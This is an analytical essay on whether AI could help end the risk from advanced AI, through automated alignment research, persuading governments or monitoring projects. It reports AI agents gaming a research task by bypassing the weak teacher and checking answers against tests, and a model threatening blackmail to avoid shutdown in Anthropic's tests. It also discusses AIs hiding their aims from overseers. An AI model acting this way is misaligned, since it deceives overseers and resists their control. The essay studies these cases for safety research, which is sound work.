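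Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares spelled out how alignment research would end the acute risk period. A research result does not stop anyone from running a dangerous AI. The leading project could use the result to align a stronger AI and have that AI deal with the others, but then the research is only preparation for another pivotal act. Or the project could publish a method so good that everybody adopts it. Soares discusses this second route in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), where he argues with imaginary versions of his colleagues. The imaginary Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wants to find a way of training AIs that makes them both capable and aligned and then give it away, since nobody will be trying to make their AI misaligned. Soares replies that this makes the problem harder, because the method would have to be unable to produce a misaligned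 AI, and people would then have to adopt it.

### A more dangerous subject than nanosystems

Yudkowsky thought humanity was unlikely to survive, but hoped that if it did, it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems. He considered this lethally dangerous, but less so than alignment research, which would require the AI to write AI code and to "model human psychology in tremendous detail". Ngo asked whether these subjects were dangerous because humans would find the work hard to oversee. Yudkowsky answered that a subject is dangerous when a powerful mind that understands it can easily think of ways to do harm. For example, an AI that knows how to write AIs could build a successor, and one that understands people could talk them into things.

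Yudkowsky expected the first usable alignment method to be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it did not need. The other 2% would be getting it to think about a dangerous topic it did need without inventing a strategy that kills everyone. An automated alignment researcher could hardly work this way, because its job is to think about how AIs deceive people and resist correction.

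The point about psychology is the weaker part of this reply, because only some alignment research needs a detailed understanding of what people want. Someone looking for the part of a neural network that represents a false statement mostly needs to know about neural networks. Paul Christiano also doubted that skill at manipulation would come first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that developers would train AIs mainly for research, give them tools for it and have many of them collaborate on it. He also expected, very weakly, that AIs would surpass people more easily at research than at manipulation, because research is so unlike anything humans evolved to do.

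The point about code is harder to avoid, since most alignment experiments involve training or modifying an AI. But AI companies did not leave this subject until last. By 2026 their agents were writing AI code every day, and their main products were chatbots that knew a great deal about people. Yudkowsky was ranking the subjects for a superintelligence, so experience with weaker systems does not prove him wrong. Still, a company can no longer keep its AIs away from these subjects by declining to automate alignment research.

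### An easier act first

Yudkowsky also replied that automating alignment research would require such extreme alignment that anyone able to do it safely should first do some other pivotal act that required less alignment. Ngo called this a crux for him.

This reply depends on there being an easier act that someone is willing to carry out. The unnamed act that Yudkowsky preferred was, like melting the world's GPUs, far outside what was politically acceptable. A company that would never attack its competitors' chips might readily put its AI to work on safety. People can also do research in small pieces, and most failed experiments waste only time.

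Three days later Yudkowsky said that, apart from building a friendly AI, he could think of nothing that somebody just barely smarter than a human could do to end the danger. He thereby conceded that alignment research needs less raw intelligence than any other candidate he could think of. He put it near the bottom of his list because people would have to place so much trust in the AI that did it. Ngo was mainly thinking about how much intelligence and agency the task needs, so to some extent the two were ranking the tasks on different scales.

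### The chicken and the egg

Yudkowsky raised the objection about trust in the same message. He had once tried to set up a project in which people would build a friendly AI themselves. He wrote that handing that job to an AI was a "full-blown chicken-and-egg" problem, because an AI that could do it safely would already be fully aligned. An AI that was not fully aligned could leave a flaw in the design, and the next AI might then serve the first one's aims.

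The objection is strongest when people hand over the whole job and use the results without checking them. It weakens to the extent that they can check the work, just as nobody has to trust a theorem-prover whose proofs pass a checker. It also weakens if the first AI only has to be aligned well enough for a limited job. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, took this view in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he proposed aligning a system just capable enough to make more alignment progress than humans can, and leaving the rest of the problem to it. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* contains a similar argument that if people get a few very specific things right, they can use AGI to get everything else right, and that someone who forgets this will overestimate the difficulty.

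Such a plan usually has several stages, in which each AI helps people align a slightly more capable one. Suppose there are ten stages and each has a 95% chance of passing on good aims. If nobody notices when a stage fails, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If people catch four out of five failures and repeat those stages until they succeed or fail unnoticed, the chance rises to about 90%. The plan therefore depends heavily on noticing failures, and an AI with bad aims has a reason to hide them.

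During the break on the first day, Soares suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether an AI capable of a pivotal act would, by default, use its outputs to steer the future. Ngo agreed that this was a crux for alignment research, but not necessarily for most other acts. Research reports are an unusually good way for an AI to steer the future, since people will build later AIs according to them.

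### What experiments can teach

Yudkowsky denied that alignment was a particularly hard scientific problem and said that this might be "the real crux", but he did not elaborate. Earlier that day, he had said he expected people to die because they could not do certain dangerous things correctly on the first try, when a single mistake would be fatal. This may be part of what he meant, since scientists ordinarily expect to be wrong many times and learn from it.

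Christiano thought that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures beforehand. For example, they can already deliberately build small misaligned models, and they have open theoretical questions to answer. He thought the real difference from ordinary engineering was that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. In his view, this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically.

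Soares had a more specific reason to distrust the experiments. He expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly carry over to a wide range of new problems while its alignment does not. He compared researchers studying today's systems to someone who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and decodes the visual cortex well enough to have a decent idea of what each animal is picturing. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scanner is little help in reading its thoughts about topology.

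If Soares is right, automated researchers could run a million experiments on present models and produce methods that all fail at the same moment. Christiano saw no reason to expect such a sudden change, because developers keep training AIs as they become more capable and can correct them as they go. So far companies have been able to retest their methods on each new model, as he expected. But Soares expects the turn to come with full AGI, so years of gradual progress beforehand don't rule it out, nor do they rule out the phase shift he predicted in 2021.

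### One brilliant researcher or many assistants

In November, Shah wrote in a draft of his newsletter summary that Yudkowsky considered it plausible but unlikely that narrow AI would become better than humans at alignment research. Yudkowsky replied by email that this was "just not plausible". He said such systems would be dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful work they are doing", however they did it. Shah proposed saying instead that an AI that helps with alignment research enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous.

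Ngo wanted to drop the word "narrow". He meant any system without the combination of intelligence and agency needed to destroy the world, and he pointed out that humans lack that combination even though they are general intelligences. That allows for a large workforce of AIs, each at most about as capable as a good human researcher.

Yudkowsky asked what a safely narrow AI would concretely do to help. Most of Shah's examples relied on AIs that know a lot about how activity inside a neural network corresponds to human concepts. He thought developers could train such an AI without making it very general. He also mentioned that AI could help review literature and write papers. Yudkowsky said that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on them. Shah thought it might not be crazy to spend that much on good personal assistants for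 researchers, but agreed that this was not the main point.

Yudkowsky then distinguished three things that people might mean by AIs helping with alignment:

- The AIs are very smart and hand over a textbook from the future with which people can easily build a safe superintelligence. This would be enough to save the world, but he expected it to kill everyone.
- They help with literature reviews, which is safe but too weak to matter.
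- People use labelled data and clever training methods to translate some of what goes on inside a neural network into ordinary language. He said this had always been the plan, and he did not expect it to be enough.

Shah said he definitely meant the last of these. Yudkowsky had similar ideas of his own, and said that at the usual success rate of 5%, testing 60 of them might produce three that worked. But he thought better transparency would only give people stronger evidence that their AIs were planning to kill them, without a way to stop the AIs. Shah answered that some of his examples, such as training an AI on cases designed to make it misbehave, would change the system as well as inspect it.

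The replies from September apply only partly to a workforce of such assistants. An assistant that can debug a training run cannot carry out some other pivotal act, so there is no easier act for it to do first. The circularity objection applies only to work that people adopt but cannot check. The danger of writing AI code is smaller for each assistant, but it remains when there are thousands of them. Ngo himself told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that a large collection of AGIs would not be much safer than one. Most of them would be copies, so if the first is misaligned, the rest will be too.

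Yudkowsky's point about ordinary science applies at least as strongly to assistants as to one brilliant AI. Running more experiments will not help much if the field lacks a good way to learn from them, whereas a brilliant researcher might find a better way. Soares made a related argument in 2022 about the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into separate services. He expected that either the services would lack the core of intelligence and be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough AGI to raise the whole alignment problem again.

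Christiano, by contrast, thought early AIs would do impressive projects by learning small tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large collaborations, at first with many humans involved. Such AIs could suggest ideas, notice problems in them and propose changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. At first he also claimed that AIs would make human work on alignment obsolete long before they understood most of the world better than people do. He withdrew this claim after a commenter objected that it set a high bar, but he still thought AIs might contribute a lot compared with humans.

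Ngo's write-up of 25 September describes a similar idea, in which people reward AIs for doing well on bounded tasks. Ngo mentioned iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme in which a person supervises a new AI with the help of many copies of the previous one. Yudkowsky wrote in the margin that he could agree with one interpretation of this, but that all the safety would come from the tasks being bounded. He gave little credit to the human feedback and none to amplification, which he did not expect to exist before the world ended.

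Christiano also said that very few people had worked on alignment. He thought MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely, so its failure to design a corrigible AI was weak evidence that nobody could. This seems right, and it is the best reason to think that much more labour, even of ordinary quality, might help.

### Telling good ideas from bad

This work is useful only if someone can tell which of it is good. Christiano wrote that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" and that Yudkowsky was overconfident in denying this for alignment research. Leike gave the same principle as one of his five reasons for optimism. It holds for much engineering. For example, testing a bicycle lock with a bolt cutter takes less skill than designing the lock.

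Yudkowsky complained to Ngo that people who lose an argument about one perpetual motion machine go away and invent a more complicated one, until they cannot follow the refutation well enough to see that they are wrong. He also said that people outside MIRI occasionally published papers claiming to have solved the problem of an AI that allows its own shutdown. MIRI had considered all of those solutions and dismissed them because they would not work for powerful agents.

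Whoever is right about those papers, the dispute suggests that alignment research is hard to check. The researchers who wrote them and the researchers who rejected them had all thought about the problem for a long time, and they disagreed about whether somebody had solved it. An AI that produced a thousand such papers would not settle that disagreement. Christiano's own post gives further reasons for caution in a footnote, which lists difficulties from his research centre's report on getting AIs to reveal what they know. One is that an AI might tamper with its sensors in ways that people could not recognise even if they examined its plan for a very long time. Another is that some bad actions have no consequences that humans can understand for many years.

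Even a fairly accurate reviewer can accept mostly bad proposals when good ones are rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the working proposals and 5% of the others. The reviewer then accepts 9 good proposals and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of the accepted proposals would work. If a second reviewer with the same error rates checks those, about 8 good and 2 or 3 bad ones remain, and the share rises to 77%. But this assumes the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If they belong to the same school of thought and are fooled by the same things, the second review adds little. If the AI's training rewards it for getting proposals accepted, it may also learn what fools them.

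Christiano proposed a partial remedy for this. Developers can keep searching until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals. The critic does not need good motives as long as training rewards it for finding real faults. This should help whenever people can recognize a correct objection once they hear it. It helps less in disputes like the one over shutdown, where both sides had already heard the objections.

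In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) set the goal of an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He called this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He thought that making superintelligence safe might take a huge amount of work in very little time, and that humans are too slow and scarce to do it alone. He divided the problem into parts, starting with the difficulty of evaluating research by AIs that are not working against people. This is a sensible place to start, because even an honest researcher can be wrong in ways nobody notices.

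Carlsmith was most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods. He was less sure about conceptual research, such as working out what would count as evidence that a much smarter AI is safe. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* he described the plan as a "one-two punch", in which people first automate the research they can check and then use it to automate the rest. For instance, AI assistants might develop better ways of detecting whether an AI is giving its honest opinion, and people could then put more weight on its opinions about conceptual questions.

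This is a better plan than asking for a complete solution, and it answers much of the circularity objection, but not all of it. Researchers can test a lie detector on models whose lies they already know about. To rely on it for a question nobody can answer, they need some reason to think it still works there, and whether it does is itself a conceptual question.

### How the idea became laboratory policy

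The leading laboratories adopted Ngo's proposal soon after Yudkowsky rejected it. In 2022 Leike described a minimum viable product for alignment, and that August OpenAI made automated alignment research part of its official approach. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a programme led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Their first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which they would then run on vast amounts of computing power.

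Its best-known experiment, published in December 2023, dealt with a future in which humans supervise AIs smarter than themselves. The researchers replaced the human with a weak model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, and had it label examples for training GPT-4. They measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovered:

(student's score after weak teaching − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

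If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% when trained on the teacher's labels and 80% when trained on perfect labels, then training on the teacher's labels has recovered three quarters of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above its teacher. This was encouraging, but ignoring a weak teacher's random errors falls far short of reporting honestly on things the teacher cannot understand.

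Superalignment lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20%. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar work. OpenAI kept pursuing automation but broadened the aim. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents were still failing more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks.

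Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguished a weak version of superalignment, in which AIs help people see what is happening inside other AIs, from a strong version, in which an AI works out how to align a superintelligence. They thought the weak version would not be enough and that an AI capable of the strong one would be too dangerous to trust. This is close to what Yudkowsky told Shah in 2021, and it has the same weakness. Much of what Christiano and Carlsmith hope for lies between the two versions, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that nothing in between is both safe enough and useful enough.

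### Experiments with automated researchers

By 2025 laboratories could begin to test what lies in between. That July, Anthropic reported on agents that audit other models. The company had earlier trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the models scoring its training would reward, even by mistake. Four teams of people tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. A single AI agent found the root cause in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. This kind of auditing suits automation because the researchers planted the fault and know the answer. They do not know it when they audit a new model, which may have faults that nobody has thought of.

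Anthropic went further in April 2026 and let agents invent methods. It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem from OpenAI's experiment, using two small open models as teacher and student. Two human researchers first spent seven days adapting the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of around $18,000.

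The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had apparently exploited features of the small models and datasets they worked with.

Some of the agents also cheated. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In a programming task, an agent could run the code against tests to see which answer was right. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results. They could do so because they understood the task well and its purpose was clear enough that ignoring the teacher obviously defeated it.

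This is real alignment research, and the agents did it faster than the people they were compared with. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, since the human baseline was a week's work by two people and a computer could score the results. Scoring also requires an answer key, which would not exist if humans were the weak teachers. In Yudkowsky's terms, the agents were finding clever training methods, the third kind of help, which he had always expected people to try. Their success is evidence against the view that useful help must come from a dangerously capable AI, but it does not show whether enough help of this kind would solve alignment.

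Agents have done worse when people had to judge the results. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and designing evaluations is an important part of safety work. Carlsmith's division predicts this pattern fairly well.

### Whether safety gains as much as capabilities

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects to Leike's approach on the grounds that assistants that can do alignment research can also do other AI research. If OpenAI trained an assistant that helped its alignment team with interpretability, the rest of the company could use the same assistant to build AGI sooner. Aligned AGI is probably much harder to build than unaligned AGI, so it would be surprising if the assistant helped more with safety than with building AGI.

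Christiano had argued that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they can probably also greatly speed up alignment research, and that arguments that self-improving AI will quickly outpace safety work are therefore wrong. He granted that this does not remove the problem, because if humans cannot solve alignment, it is unclear why AIs would.

The best evidence on the capabilities side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the following month. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot examine the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.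 A comparable figure for alignment would be hard to produce, since there is no agreed scale for measuring progress.

If AI sped up alignment and capabilities research equally, whichever was going to finish first still would. Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, dangerous AI is 8 years away and a solution to alignment is 12 years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 4 years and the solution in 6, which is still too late. For the solution to arrive first, the speed-up for alignment research has to be more than one and a half times the speed-up for capabilities research.

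The work that AI cannot speed up may make this worse. Suppose AI does most research tasks ten times faster, but 10% of capabilities work and 40% of alignment work is human judgement that takes as long as before. Capabilities research then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, and alignment research takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46. Dangerous AI arrives in about a year and a half, and alignment takes five and a half years. Researchers have done about a quarter of the alignment work when dangerous AI arrives, compared with two thirds if they had no AI help. The percentages are invented, but the effect has the same direction whenever alignment needs a larger share of slow human judgement than capabilities work does, which seems likely for the conceptual part.

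A company can offset this by giving its safety researchers more of the assistants' time, or by holding back capabilities work while safety research catches up. Its managers have to choose to do so, however good the assistants are. OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised to its Superalignment team, which suggests that such a commitment is hard to keep when competitors are using the same kind of assistants to build better models.

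## Persuading governments of the danger

A government could force a company to slow down if it will not do so voluntarily. On 8 September 2021, near the end of his second session with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that AI might help persuade governments. It would provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the coming danger compelling enough to scare the world's key decision-makers into holding back AI progress. He predicted that Yudkowsky would not consider this pivotal enough.

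Yudkowsky replied with a single sentence equating sufficiently compelling arguments with "superhuman manipulation", which he called "just about the worst domain to try to align". Ngo did not press him, saying that he felt less of an expert on geopolitics than on cognition and that geopolitics was a more sensitive subject to discuss in public. The proposal therefore got far less attention than theorem-proving, although it had a much more direct path to ending the acute risk period.

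The reply covers only arguments, but Ngo had also listed demonstrations and proofs. Proofs offer little here, because nobody can yet state the danger precisely enough for a proof checker. Demonstrations are more promising, and "arguments" could mean several things. Yudkowsky's objection applies to an AI told to change a president's mind by whatever means work. It applies less well to an AI asked to look for true evidence, which people would then check and present themselves. People could also publish a record of an AI misbehaving and let officials draw their own conclusions, which takes no superhuman skill at persuasion.

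### An AI that aims to convince

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. "Sufficiently compelling" covers both because it describes only the effect on the listener. Rewarding an AI for that effect gives it no incentive to prefer good reasons to deception. Similarly, an AI trained on people's approval of its plans may learn to win approval instead of planning well.

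CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) gives some evidence of this in a mild form, citing research in *Science* which found that chatbots make less accurate claims the harder they push. An AI built to persuade a head of government would have to push much harder. It would need a detailed model of that person's fears, loyalties and advisers, which is the kind of psychological knowledge Yudkowsky least wanted an AI to have. The people running it would also have to read what it wrote, which would expose them to the same persuasion.

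Opponents such as chip manufacturers could also use the same persuasive AI to argue that the danger is imaginary. If the AI can convince people of anything, the result depends on who uses it more, and those warning of the danger gain no advantage from being right.

On this reading of the proposal, Yudkowsky's objection seems right. It leaves open how persuasive AI actually is, which researchers have since measured.

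### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

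The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second round after studying the AI that had beaten them. All figures below are points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
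|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best online workers, chosen by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

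The AIs seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

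Most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AIs had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by the humans had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. When the researchers offered people a new bonus after about four and a half months, the effect on donations had also vanished.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people do not notice. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a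 yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into everyday help, but it does not show that covert argument is weak once it starts. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, and most people do not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude more broadly that survey experiments overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

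Political campaigns have the same difficulty. One firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million AI-written texts before the US midterms in November 2026 and had about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 texts. Even if each conversation moved somebody by 13 points, the average effect would be 0.15 points per text. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) reports that sponsors spent over $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Such advertisements attacked Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico, who both won.

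*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that AI's success at persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can buy the technology. This is probably right about elections but less certain for private attempts to influence individuals, since people who fell for one would have little reason to say so.

### What this says about heads of government

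Neither experiment tested heads of government, and the results do not transfer easily to them. The participants were members of the public who had only a small payment at stake, whereas a head of government who restricts AI has to oppose powerful companies and win the support of a cabinet, a legislature and perhaps some allies. Officials also have staff who can check a long list of claims after a meeting. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AIs' lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

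The source of the lead matters even more. Typing speed strongly affects the result of a 14-minute chat, and the platform stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text. A team of experts with a month to write a briefing for a minister would face neither limit. But a persuader that needs to convince only one leader could spend months preparing for that person, which no experiment has tried.

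The AIs of 2026 are therefore superhuman persuaders in a narrow sense, but their effect is modest and fades. They reached this level without being the master manipulators Yudkowsky had in mind, and nothing suggests that they could scare a government into stopping a profitable industry. For now, an AI that tries to convince people looks too weak for Ngo's purpose. If a later one were strong enough, the objection about alignment would fully apply.

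### Evidence that people can check

Suppose researchers ask an AI to search a million records of other AIs at work for cases in which one switched off its own monitoring, and it returns twelve. People read the twelve records, confirm that the events happened, reproduce some of them and write the report, so it makes no difference how eloquently the AI described its findings. Anthropic's auditing agents already do something similar, and sometimes found the fault that researchers had planted in a model.

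This depends on facts changing minds, which they seem to do. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked with people about conspiracy theories they believed. One version had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. It lowered belief by 11.6 points on average, about as much as the version told to persuade. Only the version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did credibly worse. A version with replies about half as long did roughly as well as the full one, so the volume of claims may matter less on some subjects than it did in the policy debates.

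An AI can still mislead with true facts, by choosing which ones to report. In the example, it might leave out the cases that involve copies of itself, or find twelve incidents at one company and overlook fifty at another. People can guard against this by running searches with different AIs and by hiding known cases in the records to see whether the AI finds them. These precautions work best for factual questions with a definite answer, and do little for a question like how likely the next generation of AI is to kill everyone, where an official has to rely on somebody's judgement.

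The AI searching for evidence also does not have to be very capable, so Yudkowsky's usual reply would be that people could start on this now. That would have been good advice in 2021, but it isn't an objection to the proposal, since Ngo wanted governments to act and did not much mind who found the evidence.

### Examples of misalignment

In his write-up of 25 September, Ngo said he expected arguments for the importance of alignment to become much stronger as people discovered more compelling examples of misaligned AI. He did not know how compelling the worst examples before a catastrophe would be, but he thought that finding and publicising them would be particularly effective advocacy and that people should prepare for it. More generally, he thought problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer, and that this was a key reason so many past predictions of doom had failed.

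Examples did appear, including one in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. In its tests, models handled the email of an invented company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Presenting such a result takes no rhetorical skill, and other researchers can repeat the test. Sceptics can correctly answer that Anthropic designed the situation to leave the model few other options.

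The larger difficulty is that a model that blackmails an imaginary executive is evidence about that model, while the case for restricting AI concerns later and much more capable ones. If Soares is right about a sharp left turn, the failures that matter most will not show up in today's systems. A very capable AI with bad aims would also have reason to behave well while people are watching. The clearest examples therefore tend to come from AIs that are too weak to hide their faults, and companies can usually correct those faults.

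Evidence of a fault in an AI may not persuade an official of the danger if the official also learns that the fault was fixed. For example, Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* (2026) that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, regards safety and alignment as engineering problems and expects the AI companies to solve them. But when Huang considers the possibility that they cannot, he becomes a safety hawk, because he is used to chips that have to work every time. A list of faults that the companies had fixed would support his present view. To change the mind of somebody like him, one would have to show that the companies had tried hard to fix a dangerous fault and failed.

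### Whether fear would help

Yudkowsky had discussed public opinion a few days before Ngo made his proposal. In the September chat with anonymous invitees, someone asked whether it was hopeless to try to make the public so afraid of AGI research that all such projects became difficult. Yudkowsky asked what this would achieve. He said a delay of three months or two years would use up a great deal of goodwill and would not save anyone unless people used the time to solve alignment. If they did, the same fear might prevent a careful project from using the solution.

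A participant pointed out that public opposition had probably delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had steered that opposition, and that it ruled out good uses along with bad ones and drove the research into other countries. With AI, he worried that opportunistic officials would turn public fear into a reason for their own country to build AGI first. He said he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he thought it lacked an explanation of how it would succeed.

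His warning applies to accurate evidence as well as scaremongering. A minister who correctly concludes that AGI could overpower any army may decide that a rival must not get it first. To avoid this, the evidence must also show that whoever builds AGI would lose control of it. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he suggested in the same chat that national security officials might explain to their foreign counterparts why stealing and running AGI code was as bad as a full nuclear launch. He was unsure that it could work, and he asked people to talk to him before trying.

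### What had changed minds by late 2026

Yudkowsky also wrote in the margin of Ngo's write-up that there would not be "some vast shift in world popular and elite opinion against AI". Five years later, opinion was moving. Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which many people who already worried about AI privately became willing to say so once they saw others do it. This is his interpretation, and he is sympathetic to those worries. If he is right, the shift did not depend on a better argument.

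Much of the pressure came from inside the AI companies. People who give up a well-paid job to deliver a warning show that they believe it, and a chatbot cannot show this. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* (2026) lists his resignation alongside the firing of three OpenAI safety employees and a day of testimony in New York City.

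Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because of alignment failures. It offered customers GPT-6.1 Sol instead, which it described as nearly as good and much cheaper. So the evidence of these failures was strong enough to stop a product, but it hardly interrupted the company's progress.

Governments mostly responded with words. The leaders of the big American technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that was only "morally binding", though it cleared the way for them to agree on safety standards together. Mowshowitz's *AI #177 Part 2* (2026) summarises a July speech by Xi Jinping as favouring openness and opposing loss of control. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which is addressed to the officials who make policy, published an essay saying that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human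 constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet.

It is hard to say which of these events caused which. The movement also had opponents, whose main tactic, according to Mowshowitz, was to attack the people and groups associated with AI safety, above all the effective altruism movement. This tactic works better against a warning that rests on somebody's judgement than against a test that other laboratories can repeat.

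AI seems to have done very little of the persuading. AI systems misbehaved, and AI agents help researchers find more misbehaviour, but people wrote the warnings, resigned and testified. AI did argue with voters on behalf of candidates. One of them, Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, which he called probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked local support.

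## Monitoring AI projects and helping states agree on limits

A government that accepts the danger still has to worry that its rivals will keep developing AGI in secret. On 8 September 2021, Ngo suggested monitoring all potential AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing.

Yudkowsky thought such monitoring was politically infeasible, judging by how countries have behaved in the past, and that any version governments would accept would be too weak to save the world once the know-how had spread. He added that AI contributed little to this plan, and asked why people shouldn't carry it out now if it was possible. He then asked readers not to try, because it "backfires badly". He did not say how, though he had recently warned that frightened officials might start a race of their own.

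The question about AI's contribution is awkward for Ngo because he had given AI no particular task. Inspectors, satellites and customs officers could do most of what he described. AI might still matter indirectly, by making governments richer or more worried, and much of the later discussion was about how much anything could influence them.

### What governments had managed before

In his 14 September session with Yudkowsky, Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's view ruled out deep cooperation on AI between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters. Yudkowsky agreed, because he was sceptical of anything that required politics to go better than it ever had.

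Yudkowsky's upper bound for cooperation between states was the Cold War. Washington and Moscow installed a direct line between their leaders, and they kept provoking each other but avoided steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky called this "lost social technology from a lost golden age" and doubted that the two countries could set up a direct line today if they didn't already have one. Ngo asked whether the same bound would hold in a world that had gone through a century's worth of change in a decade, and Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect the world to last long enough to change that much.

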